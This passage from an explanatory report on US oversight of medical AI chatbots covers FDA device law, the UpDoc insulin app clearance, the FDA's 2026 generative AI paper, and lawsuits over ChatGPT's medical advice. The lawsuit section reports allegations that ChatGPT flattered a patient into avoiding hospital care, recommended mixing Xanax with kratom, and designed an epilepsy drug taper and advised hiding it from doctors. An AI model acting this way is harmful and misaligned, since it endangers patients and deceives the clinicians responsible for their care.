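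The free speech objection is harder to answer. Drug and device makers have long argued that the FDA violates the First Amendment when it uses their truthful statements to prove intended use. The agency responds that it regulates the sale of a product and uses the statements only as evidence, and several courts have accepted this argument. The argument works for OpenAI's advertising but only partly for ChatGPT's answers, because there the product itself consists of words, and the government would be deciding whether a company may provide them.

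The government would have a stronger case for regulating individual dosing advice than general explanations. A maker could argue that an explanation of diabetes resembles a page in a medical textbook, which anyone can publish without the FDA's permission. That argument is weaker when an assistant applies medical knowledge to one person's records and tells that person what to do. The FDA already regulates software whose only output is a recommended insulin dose. Courts have not settled the matter. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

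In an interview published in March, FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said the agency's older framework was "stifling innovation" (Healthcare Brew, *FDA Commissioner Marty Makary talks the 'AI revolution' at the agency*, 2026). He also said society had decided to accept that ChatGPT or a Google search would sometimes give people inaccurate medical information.

Chatbots are hard for the FDA to review because it usually evaluates a defined function in a particular version of a product, while a chatbot can answer an unlimited range of questions and its maker may replace the model several times a year. But the FDA routinely permits devices with known error rates when their benefits justify the risk, so it would not have to shut a product down over one wrong answer, contrary to what Makary suggested in January. It could also start with the most dangerous functions, such as dosing.

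His comparison with Google is also weaker for a product that reads medical records. Someone who searches for "A1c 6.8" sees pages written for everybody and must work out which apply. A record-connected assistant does that for the patient, which makes its answer more useful but mistakes harder to notice. *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*, a STAT article by clinical safety researchers, found reasons for cautious enthusiasm about better access to advice but warned that medicine was not ready for AI tools and chatbots that operate autonomously.

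### A gap in the law or a choice not to enforce it

None of these practical objections shows that the FDA lacks authority. The law has a gap only where the statute does not reach a function, such as explaining what A1c means. Congress created much of that gap deliberately in 2016, and closing it would generally take another act of Congress. Decision support for professionals is a partial exception, because HHS can bring such software back under the device rules if it finds, after public comment, that the software is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences.

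By contrast, the statute very likely already covers dosing advice and diagnosis for patients if the maker intends its assistant to provide them. The FDA would need evidence of intended use and a decision to act, but no new law. An official who calls both situations a "gap" understates the FDA's power.

Congress expressly preserved the FDA's freedom not to enforce its rules against particular devices in the Cures Act. The Supreme Court had already considered the agency's discretion in *Heckler v. Chaney* in 1985, after death row prisoners asked the FDA to stop states from executing people with drugs it had approved only for medical purposes. The Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. Martin and Peile's view that the FDA should be obligated to act against ChatGPT Health is therefore a policy proposal, and a court would be unlikely to order it.

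The FDA exercises this freedom over symptom checklists through a published policy that developers can plan around. The January documents contain no such policy for general-purpose assistants, so companies have little more to go on than Makary's remarks and the absence of enforcement. Neither a published policy nor a lack of enforcement makes a device legal if it lacks a clearance it needs. The FDA is not bound by its guidance or by the discussion paper it published in August 2026.

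Companies therefore carry a risk that they would not face if the law had a true gap. Gonzalez and Newberger note that when the FDA declines to enforce a rule instead of reading the exclusion more broadly, it keeps the flexibility to change its mind. In the WHOOP case, the agency went from a warning letter to a policy that allowed similar products in less than six months, and a later commissioner could reverse that policy just as quickly.

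Patients cannot sue to enforce the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act themselves, so someone who takes a harmful dose on a chatbot's advice cannot ask a court to apply the device rules that the FDA has not enforced.

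## UpDoc and the FDA's 2026 discussion paper: what device oversight would require

On December 23, 2025, two weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, the FDA cleared a diabetes app as a medical device. The app, made by UpDoc, a small company in Mountain View, California, talks to patients and tells them how much insulin to take. Insulin dosing is the clearest example of a function that would make an assistant connected to medical records a device. UpDoc therefore has legal duties that the makers of ChatGPT and Claude do not have in practice.

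### What UpDoc's language model may decide

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes UpDoc as a prescription product for adults with type 2 diabetes. A doctor or other trained provider uses a web portal to set each patient's plan, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting doses, and how to handle non-emergency high or low blood sugar. Patients report their blood glucose, meals, symptoms and doses by typing or speaking, and the app can also take readings from a glucose monitor.

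The law firm Steptoe explains in *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* that a language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm works out the dose. The consultancy Innolitics describes a patent with the same design in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*. In the patent, the language model turns what the patient says into structured answers, which a separate clinical algorithm uses. The patent doesn't prove how the finished product works, but it matches the FDA's description.

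Suppose a doctor prescribes 10 units of insulin a night and sets the software to add 2 units whenever the last three morning blood sugar readings average more than 130. The patient reports 115, 128 and 126, which average 123, so the dose stays at 10. The language model can collect the readings and relay the instruction, but it cannot raise the dose to 12 units on its own judgment.

This design prevents the model from inventing a dose, but the model could still record a number incorrectly. If it recorded "one fifteen" as 150, the average would rise to about 135, and the algorithm would raise the dose because it correctly applied the doctor's rule to a wrong number. The FDA does not report in its summary how often UpDoc's software makes such mistakes.

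### The evidence behind the clearance

UpDoc used the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. It compared its product with d-Nav, an earlier system that also gives patients insulin instructions under a provider's plan. The FDA decided on the application in 85 days.

In the summary, the FDA marked clinical studies "not applicable." UpDoc instead submitted software tests, a risk analysis, cybersecurity documents, and studies in which patients and providers carried out the critical tasks. The FDA concluded that both groups could complete these tasks without errors that would endanger patients, but it did not publish the number of participants or their results.

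The lack of a clinical trial is normal for a 510(k), and it makes some sense here because a doctor sets the dosing rule. It also means the clearance is not evidence that UpDoc's patients control their diabetes better than other patients.

### Whether UpDoc counts as generative AI

According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced the clearance on June 25, 2026, and described its product as the first medical device software with patient-facing large language models. But in September a spokesperson for HHS, the FDA's parent department, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component and no "generative AI-enabled device."

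Both statements can be true. In its decision summary, the FDA describes a "Conversation Service" that lets patients report data by voice or text, but never mentions a language model or generative AI. The agency lists the product under "Calculator, Drug Dose" in its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. In a paper for a 2024 advisory meeting, the FDA had reserved the term "GenAI-enabled device" for products in which generative models are integral to the output or functionality.

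UpDoc's patients can enter their readings by hand, and the fixed algorithm calculates the dose either way. The FDA could therefore have seen the language model as a convenient way to enter data into a calculator. UpDoc could reply that the model is integral for patients who rely on the voice feature. The summary fits the first view better, although the FDA does not explain its reasoning there.

UpDoc's clearance is therefore a poor precedent for an assistant that reads someone's records and chooses a dose itself. OpenAI could not simply cite UpDoc as an equivalent product, because no doctor sets a dosing rule for ChatGPT to follow.

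### What comes with device status

Most of the duties below, including clearance, would apply to any assistant function that the FDA regulated as a device, unless the agency exempted it.

**Premarket review.** The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. It exempts most low-risk devices from review, usually requires a 510(k) for moderate-risk devices such as UpDoc, and generally requires stronger evidence, often from clinical trials, for high-risk ones. A new kind of low- or moderate-risk device with no equivalent on the market can go through De Novo review, in which the FDA also sets requirements for later products like it. An assistant that chose doses itself would probably need De Novo or high-risk review. OpenAI released ChatGPT Health without going through any of these reviews.

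A device maker must have a **quality system**: it must document what its product is supposed to do, test the product against those requirements, investigate complaints and correct the causes of problems. The FDA can inspect the company for compliance. OpenAI also tests its models, but the FDA doesn't inspect how it handles complaints, such as one about a wrong dose.

**Reports of injuries and malfunctions.** A maker generally has 30 days to tell the FDA after learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. Suppose a real patient with asthma followed the advice ChatGPT Health gave in the Mount Sinai test, waited a day and ended up in intensive care. If the function were a regulated device, OpenAI would have to report the case once it found out, and the FDA would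 normally publish a version of the report. Many device injuries still go unreported because makers don't always learn about them.

**Control of changes.** A company needs a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. It can avoid repeated applications by getting the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan," which lists future changes and the tests for each. UpDoc's plan covers six categories of changes, such as adding Spanish, supporting new insulins and raising the maximum dose a provider can set. The software must pass every test, and the dosing logic must stay deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. None of the six categories mentions replacing the language model. Since January, by contrast, OpenAI has moved its health features from a version of GPT-5 mini to newer models without asking the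 FDA.

**Recalls.** A maker that fixes or withdraws a device to reduce a health risk must generally report this to the FDA within 10 working days. If a device has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death, the agency can order the company to stop distributing it and warn users, and can then order a recall. A software recall is often just an update, but it helps patients because the company has to tell them about the defect.

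Device status would leave most of the privacy problems unsolved. The FDA reviews the cybersecurity of connected devices, but it does not decide whether a company may train its models on a patient's conversations, and clearance does not make a company subject to HIPAA.

### Two advisory meetings and a discussion paper

The FDA has been considering generative AI in devices since at least November 2024, when its Digital Health Advisory Committee held its first meeting. The committee of outside experts discussed how to test products whose answers vary and how to monitor them after release. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that members debated whether the FDA, the manufacturers or the health systems using the products should be accountable for them. Some questioned whether the FDA should be involved at all.

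Companies and doctors also disagreed afterward. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its review pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss mental health chatbots. In its briefing paper, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), the FDA wrote that it had not authorized any AI device for mental health. It also acknowledged that users may not know the difference between a medical device and a wellness app. Experts at the meeting worried about people seeking support from unregulated chatbots, some of which falsely claimed to be therapists.

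On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. Many companies had expected draft guidance. On its page for the paper, the agency says that the document is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose any change in policy. The FDA did not address whether it already has the legal power to do what it describes.

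### The two axes of risk

The FDA suggests judging a function by what it does and by how much harm a wrong output could cause. Functions range from giving general information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The consequences of a wrong output range from limited to severe.

The consultancy Innolitics, which helps companies get devices cleared, gives the FDA's examples of low and high risk in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency room is high risk, as is advising a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin, even though the software only provides words. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without a doctor is lower risk than starting a clot-dissolving treatment for stroke without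 one.

The FDA did not place ChatGPT or Claude on this grid. Its examples suggest roughly these positions for the functions of a record-connected assistant:

| What the assistant does | Activity | Consequences of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Explains what "hemoglobin A1c" means | Gives information | Limited |
| Summarizes ten years of test results | Gives information; more directive if it says what to do next | Usually limited, but serious if it hides an urgent result |
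| Names a likely diagnosis | Between informing and directing | From limited for a mild rash to severe for cancer |
| Says whether a symptom needs emergency care | Directs action | Severe for chest pain |
| Suggests a dose change | Directs action | Severe for insulin |
| Orders a prescription refill by itself | Takes action | Depends on the drug and on who checks the order |

OpenAI's agents, called dots, make the last row worth considering, although ordering a refill may be an administrative task that the FDA doesn't regulate.

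A single conversation can also move across the grid. The patient with an A1c of 6.8 percent may first ask what the number means and later ask whether to take a relative's leftover metformin. The FDA suggests judging how conversations realistically develop, which would make it hard for a company to rely on the opening question being harmless.

According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA believes that adding a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" or avoiding words like "should" may not make an instruction less directive. The FDA also says a function may rank higher on the harm axis if patients use it, because they often cannot check the answer.

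The FDA would count it as an error when software directs people to care that is either more or less urgent than they need. ChatGPT Health made both kinds of error in the Mount Sinai test.

### Testing software the way medicine tests doctors

The FDA is considering an approach to generative AI similar to medical training, because no company can test every question a user might type. Medical schools cannot test students on every patient either, so they examine students' knowledge and then have them practice under supervision.

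The company would first have to run a large set of test cases on the finished product that patients use, not just on the underlying model. For a record-connected assistant, this should mean testing the record link too, which the Mount Sinai researchers did not do.

The FDA lists ten elements that such tests could cover. Several match weaknesses that researchers and users have already found in chatbots:

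- Recognizing emergencies without sending everyone to the hospital.
- Expressing uncertainty. The FDA would treat false confidence about contested or outdated information as a safety failure.
- Handling numbers, including doses and implausible values.
- Giving consistent answers when someone repeats or rewords a question.

The remaining elements include staying within the product's approved purpose, working equally well for different groups of patients, and, for agents, stopping for human approval before an irreversible action.

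The company would set the passing score in advance, and the graders would have to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. An AI model could grade the answers if it met the same standard. OpenAI's own results on its HealthBench test would probably not be enough by themselves.

The company would then test the product in real or realistic clinical conditions. Depending on the risk, it might run the product on past patients' data, run it in the background without showing anyone its answers, have actors play patients, ask doctors to judge real cases, or run a prospective study. The choice of test matters because Bean and colleagues found that models did much worse with real users than on their own. A background test wouldn't reveal that problem, since no patient would read the answers.

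The FDA also has to decide how well the software must perform. It suggested comparing software with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice" (quoted in Axios, *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026). The panel is probably the stricter standard, because a group of experts can catch mistakes that an ordinary doctor would make. Supporters of chatbots might prefer a third comparison, with what patients would do if they had no doctor to ask.

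### Monitoring after release and files on the underlying models

The paper's most consequential question may be whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. Companies could repeat the original tests regularly, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance.

Innolitics, a consultancy that would profit from building the monitoring systems, strongly favors this trade. It argues that a study before release tests one version of the product at one moment and can cost enough to bankrupt a company, while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more skeptical. She points out that the FDA has proposed similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them, and that some of the monitoring ideas may require new legal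 powers.

The argument for monitoring is fairly strong for a small product that a clinic introduces gradually. It is weaker for an assistant that millions of people can use on the first day, because many of them may act on bad advice before anyone reviews a sample of conversations. But the large number of conversations would also help a company find rare errors quickly if it looked for them.

The FDA is already trying something like this in a pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect data from real patients without premarket authorization. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

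Updates are another problem because many device makers build on a model from a company such as OpenAI, which can change it at any time. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of possible controls, from keeping internal records of a change to getting the FDA's permission before making it. A change plan like UpDoc's works best when the company can say in advance what will change, but few device makers can predict what the next version of another company's model will do.

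The FDA therefore asked about voluntary, confidential files on foundation models. A developer could tell the agency about its model's training data, known failures and safeguards, and about its plans for notifying customers of updates. A device maker could then refer to that file in its application without seeing the developer's secrets. The file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe.

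These files would do little to bring ChatGPT itself under oversight. OpenAI could file information on a GPT model to help a hospital software company get a device cleared, while still offering the same model to patients outside that process. The FDA acknowledged that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information.

### The question the FDA left open

The grid applies only to functions that already qualify as devices. A function's high position on it, such as that of advice about chest pain, does not determine whether the function is legally a device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls device status a threshold issue and notes that the FDA did not say which features it considers devices or which it would leave alone. The agency also did not explain how the grid relates to the three existing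 risk classes.

This uncertainty affects what companies build. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" because nobody wants to be the test case.

### What the comments asked for

The FDA took comments until October 19 and received more than 500, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, based its letter, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), partly on feedback from device makers, health systems and foundation model developers, so the letter partly reflects AI companies' concerns.

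The Chamber supports the two axes but wants the FDA to decide whether a function is a device before ranking its risk. It also asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could otherwise rate similar products differently. It warns that sharp boundaries on the grid would encourage companies to design products around the categories instead of the actual risk. It wants the FDA to test specific tasks, such as recognizing when a patient needs urgent care, instead of general "competency." These requests are sensible, and the last is closer to the FDA's own list of ten elements than the Chamber suggests.

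The Chamber's most important request for assistants connected to medical records is that the FDA not presume a function is riskier just because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future doctor's visit with one that recommends an immediate change in medication. The distinction is fair, but the maker of a consumer assistant cannot know that the visit will happen, since many people use chatbots to decide whether to see a doctor.

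Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, since the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own products. Hospitals can at least check the tools they buy, but no hospital checks ChatGPT for a patient who uses it at home, so the providers' argument is even stronger there. Courts are now considering the separate question of who pays when someone gets hurt.

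In its response to the FDA, the American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' group, called for risk-based oversight (AMA). In April, it had gone further, urging Congress to require FDA review once a chatbot's output functions as clinical care (Medical Economics, *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots*, 2026).

Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, which represents young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive in September that he wanted more oversight of chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health. This would be difficult under device law, which depends on intended use. UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, also interviewed by MedTech Dive, praised the FDA's paper and warned that without the agency's leadership, companies would face conflicting rules or a backlash against bad actors. Elad Walach, who runs the medical imaging company Aidoc,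 told the publication that specific guidance would be helpful but not critical. Both companies already deal with the FDA, so they have less to lose from regulation than a company whose chatbot has never been through FDA review.

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that in early November the FDA still only planned to develop a policy. Covington expects that a formal policy could take months or years. The agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but issued its main guidance documents years later. In the meantime, it made policy through individual decisions, and it accepted the first change control plans as early as 2020, before Congress had expressly authorized them.

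## Lawsuits over harmful advice: who answers when an assistant is wrong

The FDA cannot make a company compensate a patient its product injured. Someone who follows an assistant's bad advice and ends up in the hospital has to sue, usually under state law. Several people or their families did so in 2026. In one case, a former pastor named Scott Winters alleges that ChatGPT's advice kept him at home in a recliner until blood clots in his lungs nearly killed him.

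### Scott Winters and the recliner

Winters, who lives in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court in San Francisco on July 22, 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. His lawyers give his account in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026). He had spent years seeing doctors about digestive and pelvic problems, and he began using ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o, in June 2024. At first he asked mostly general questions, but by early 2025 he was asking about a prostate test and ChatGPT was writing him supplement schedules.

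On June 8, 2025, Winters became too dizzy to finish a sermon. An emergency crew examined him and said he seemed stable. ChatGPT then told him he had dysautonomia, a malfunction of the nerves that regulate functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to recover in his recliner. It said he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend." It called his choice not to go to the hospital "incredibly brave" when he mentioned that people at his church thought he was crazy for it.

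On July 13, Winters called 911 with chest pain and shortness of breath, hours after ChatGPT had told him that tenderness in his groin was "not something dangerous." Doctors found massive clots in both lungs and concluded that the clots had developed because he moved so little. One doctor wrote, "I do not believe he has any dysautonomia."

Winters had uploaded medical records to ChatGPT, including X-rays and lab results, and its memory feature had stored notes about his health. He could not have linked a hospital account, because OpenAI did not offer that until January 2026. His lawyers don't connect the uploaded files to the advice about the recliner, which ChatGPT seems to have based mainly on symptoms and blood pressure readings he typed in.

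Winters wants damages and a court order that would pause ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe. OpenAI has responded publicly that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals. No ruling on the merits had been reported by early December, so his allegations remain untested. His lawyers also chose which parts of the conversations to quote. They seem to have adapted some passages of the complaint from other cases. For example, they ask for "survival damages," which California reserves for the estates of people who have died. They can correct that by amending the complaint.

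### Two deaths and ten states

The family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, sued OpenAI two months before the Winters suit. They allege that ChatGPT "actively recommended" mixing the sedative Xanax with kratom, an herbal drug, on the day he overdosed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* nonetheless repeats a description of the Winters case as the first known suit to argue that a general-purpose chatbot should be liable for bad medical advice.

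In October, the parents of Bowen Wan, an Amazon engineer with epilepsy who died in February, sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure drug (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*) and advised her to hide the changes from her doctors (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*). She went from 400 milligrams a day to zero, according to the complaint as reported in EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026).

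On June 1, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) lists dangerous medical advice among the state's allegations, alongside help with planning killings and instructions for suicide. In the *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General objects to social media posts that promoted ChatGPT for managing health care without disclosing that it can be wrong.

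Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but share the same lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and then abused it, partly by "dispensing dangerous medical advice," in the words of *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. This response concerns teenagers and does little to address a complaint about medical advice to adults.

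California followed with a lawsuit in November, accusing OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and creating a public nuisance (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)).

### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, a patient must prove that the company owed them a duty of reasonable care, failed to meet it, and injured them as a result. Companies generally owe this duty to people whom their products could foreseeably hurt.

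Access to a medical record makes some injuries much easier to foresee. Suppose the patient with a hemoglobin A1c of 6.8 percent asks whether to take a relative's leftover metformin, and the linked hospital record lists severe kidney disease, which can make the drug dangerous. Without the record, an assistant could only mention kidney disease as a general risk. If it has the record and still says yes, the company's product has failed to account for a warning in the data available to it.

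In a similar case about pharmacies, *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (2002), the Illinois Supreme Court held that Wal-Mart had to warn a customer or her doctor about a prescribed drug that was dangerous for her, because it had asked about her allergies and stored the answers in its computer. Pharmacists in Illinois generally had no duty to warn customers about a prescribed drug's risks. The ruling does not bind California courts, and OpenAI could reply that none of its staff looked at the patient's record. That reply is weaker if the company invited the patient to connect the record so that its software could use it.

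Causation may be harder for Winters to prove. His doctors thought that earlier, smaller clots might have caused his dizziness. This helps him argue that a hospital could have caught the problem in June, but it also lets OpenAI argue that he was already ill before ChatGPT advised rest. The company can also point out that an emergency crew had found him stable and that people close to him had urged him to get care.

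Blaming Winters would probably reduce what OpenAI owes instead of ending the case. California courts reduce damages by the injured person's share of the fault, so if a jury found $1 million in losses and held him 40 percent responsible, OpenAI would owe up to $600,000. California also caps licensed doctors' liability for a surviving patient's pain and suffering at $470,000 in 2026, but that cap does not protect OpenAI.

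### Product liability

An injured person can win a strict product liability claim without proving that the company was careless, but must show that the product had a defect and that the defect injured them during a foreseeable use. California has two tests for a defective design. A design fails the first if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, once the plaintiff shows that the design contributed to the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

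Winters says the defects include ChatGPT's flattery, its memory, and its failure to end conversations during a medical crisis. His lawyers argue that a safer design was feasible because OpenAI already made ChatGPT refuse requests for copyrighted song lyrics. They also quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous." OpenAI was describing an update it withdrew in April 2025, before the advice about the recliner.

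*When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a McGuireWoods article on a suit over a young man's suicide, calls such claims novel. OpenAI's main objection would be that advice is not a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), which is unrelated to Scott Winters, two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that strict liability did not apply to the ideas in a book. It distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It also suggested that faulty software might be a product.

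An answer based on a patient's own record resembles the chart more than the encyclopedia, because the patient uses it to make a particular decision. In May 2025, the federal judge in Florida who declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech also let product claims against Character.AI proceed, but only over defects in the app, not over the ideas its chatbot expressed. Winters's complaint about flattery doesn't fit clearly into either category. A software fault that loaded another patient's record would be a much clearer defect.

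Linked medical records could also help OpenAI defend itself. If they make answers more useful, as clinicians found in the Google study, the company can cite that benefit to offset the risks of the design.

### Failure to warn

A company can also be liable for a well-designed product if it did not adequately warn users about a hidden danger that it knew or should have known about. The patient must show that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury.

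According to Winters's lawyers, the only label read "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info." In October 2024, ChatGPT also told him to consult a health care provider about numbness in his thigh. His lawyers include a graph of such reminders and say they became rarer as he used ChatGPT more, which would be a serious weakness in a warning system.

OpenAI would answer that it told users to check important information and that everyone knows a chatbot is not a doctor. The evidence of Winters's dependence also hurts him on this point. If he stayed home despite the pleas of people he knew, a jury might doubt that a larger label would have persuaded him to go to the hospital.

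General labels may be weak protection. MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* cites an early-stage study in which AI advice made people more confident and less willing to admit uncertainty, particularly when the advice was wrong. A linked record lets a company give more specific warnings. If the record shows that a patient takes an anti-seizure drug, and the patient asks about the dose, the assistant can warn that stopping the drug may cause dangerous seizures. Because such a warning is specific and costs the company little, a court could more easily find that the company should have given it.

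### Consumer protection

State consumer protection laws ban deceptive and unfair business practices, much as Section 5 does federally. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that the eight states rely on these laws and argue that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests. A state generally has to prove that the marketing was misleading, but not that ChatGPT caused any particular patient's illness, so it avoids the main difficulty in Winters's case.

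OpenAI could reply that its general statements about safety were not specific promises about medical accuracy, and that it disclosed that mistakes were possible. That reply would be harder to make for a product called Health. Someone invited to connect ten years of hospital records could reasonably expect the assistant to read them competently, even if a disclaimer elsewhere rules out diagnosis. The states would still need evidence of what OpenAI promised and how the product performed.

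These claims offer injured patients little money. The states mainly seek court orders and penalties. A private plaintiff under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property and can recover only what the company took. Winters argues that he gave valuable personal data in exchange for the service. The price of the subscription he bought in June 2025 is a simpler loss, but a refund would cover little of his hospital care.

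### Practicing medicine without a license

California forbids practicing medicine without a license, and Winters's lawyers say OpenAI broke that law when ChatGPT diagnosed him and designed his treatment. They rely on a rule called negligence per se, under which a court presumes the company was negligent if it broke a safety law, the violation caused the injury, and the law exists to protect people like Winters from this kind of harm. OpenAI must then show that it acted with due care.

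The use of records strengthens this claim, because reading a patient's X-ray and naming a disease looks more like practicing medicine than explaining what an X-ray is does. OpenAI would reply that the licensing law governs people, that ChatGPT provides information, and that punishing it for that would restrict speech. It could add that a missing license does not make advice wrong, which matters because Winters still has to connect his injury to bad advice.

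A disclaimer might not be enough under California law. The state lets unlicensed practitioners, such as homeopaths, offer some services if they disclose that they are not doctors. But this exception does not cover anyone who recommends stopping a prescribed drug, or who willfully diagnoses and treats someone in a way that risks serious harm. If the allegations about Bowen Wan are true, ChatGPT recommended stopping a prescribed drug.

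### Laws against posing as a clinician

California's AB 489, in force since January 1, 2026, bars AI developers and the businesses that use their systems from implying, in advertising or in the product, that a licensed human professional is providing the care or advice. A chatbot that introduces itself as "Dr. Lee, board-certified cardiologist" would very likely violate it. The boards that license health professionals can enforce the law, but it does not expressly let patients sue.

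Winters's lawyers also cite AB 489, although ChatGPT advised him six months before the law took effect. They argue that the chatbot's confident tone and its use of his medical history implied that it was licensed. That stretches the law's wording, which concerns terms and phrases suggesting a licensed human, because a user can find ChatGPT authoritative and still know that it is software.

AB 489 would not apply to an assistant that stated at the top of every answer that it is an AI without a medical license and then recommended a dangerous dose. Illinois went further in 2025 by prohibiting companies from offering AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it, regardless of how they describe the chatbot. But that law covers only therapy, so it would not have helped someone asking about dizziness or seizure drugs.

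### Section 230 and the fine print

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so a patient generally can't sue Facebook over a stranger's post about a fake cancer cure. The protection does not cover information the service itself helped create.

ChatGPT composed the messages to Winters, so OpenAI would struggle to attribute them to anyone else. OpenAI could argue that the model only recombines what other people have written. This argument is strongest when an assistant quotes a web page or repeats an error from the hospital's chart. It is much weaker when the assistant applies medical knowledge to one person's record, because no website advised that patient to take metformin. At the 2023 Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230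 would not protect content an AI generates, but the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

OpenAI could also defend itself with its terms, which have limited damages to $100 or what the user paid in the previous year, whichever is greater, and required most disputes to go to private arbitration. California's courts don't always enforce such limits. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the state's supreme court rejected a waiver that a hospital required patients to sign before admission. The comparison is imperfect because people need a hospital more than they need a chatbot, but a court would be very reluctant to enforce a $100 limit for a near-fatal injury.

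OpenAI also revised its usage policies in October 2025. Winters's lawyers read the new version as forbidding users to seek personalized medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. OpenAI could accuse later users of breaking that rule. But less than three months later, the company began inviting people to connect their medical records, which makes it awkward to blame them for asking what the records mean.

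### Whether lawsuits can stand in for review

Lawsuits work best for severe injuries that closely follow specific advice. The patient usually has a complete transcript, which is rare for a conversation with a doctor. A successful suit can pay for years of care, and lawyers can obtain evidence that exposes safety problems no regulator has asked about. The threat of damages may also lead companies to change their products. OpenAI introduced stricter safeguards for teenagers in August 2026, after a series of suits over young users, although it might have done so anyway.

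Most harm from bad advice will probably never lead to a lawsuit. A patient told to wait two days may be sicker for longer and never learn that an earlier visit would have helped. A family may not know that a relative had asked a chatbot about stopping a drug. Even a clear error may cost someone only a few hundred dollars, far less than a lawyer and a medical expert would charge. The Harvard Medical Practice Study found that fewer than 2 percent of patients injured by negligence in New York hospitals in 1984 filed a malpractice claim. The rate for chatbots could easily be lower, since there is not yet a verdict for a plaintiff to encourage lawyers.

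Lawsuits are also slow. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, five months before Winters sued over it. By the time a jury judges the model's design, several generations of successors may have advised millions of people. Premarket review could have tested how ChatGPT handled worsening dizziness before anyone relied on it.

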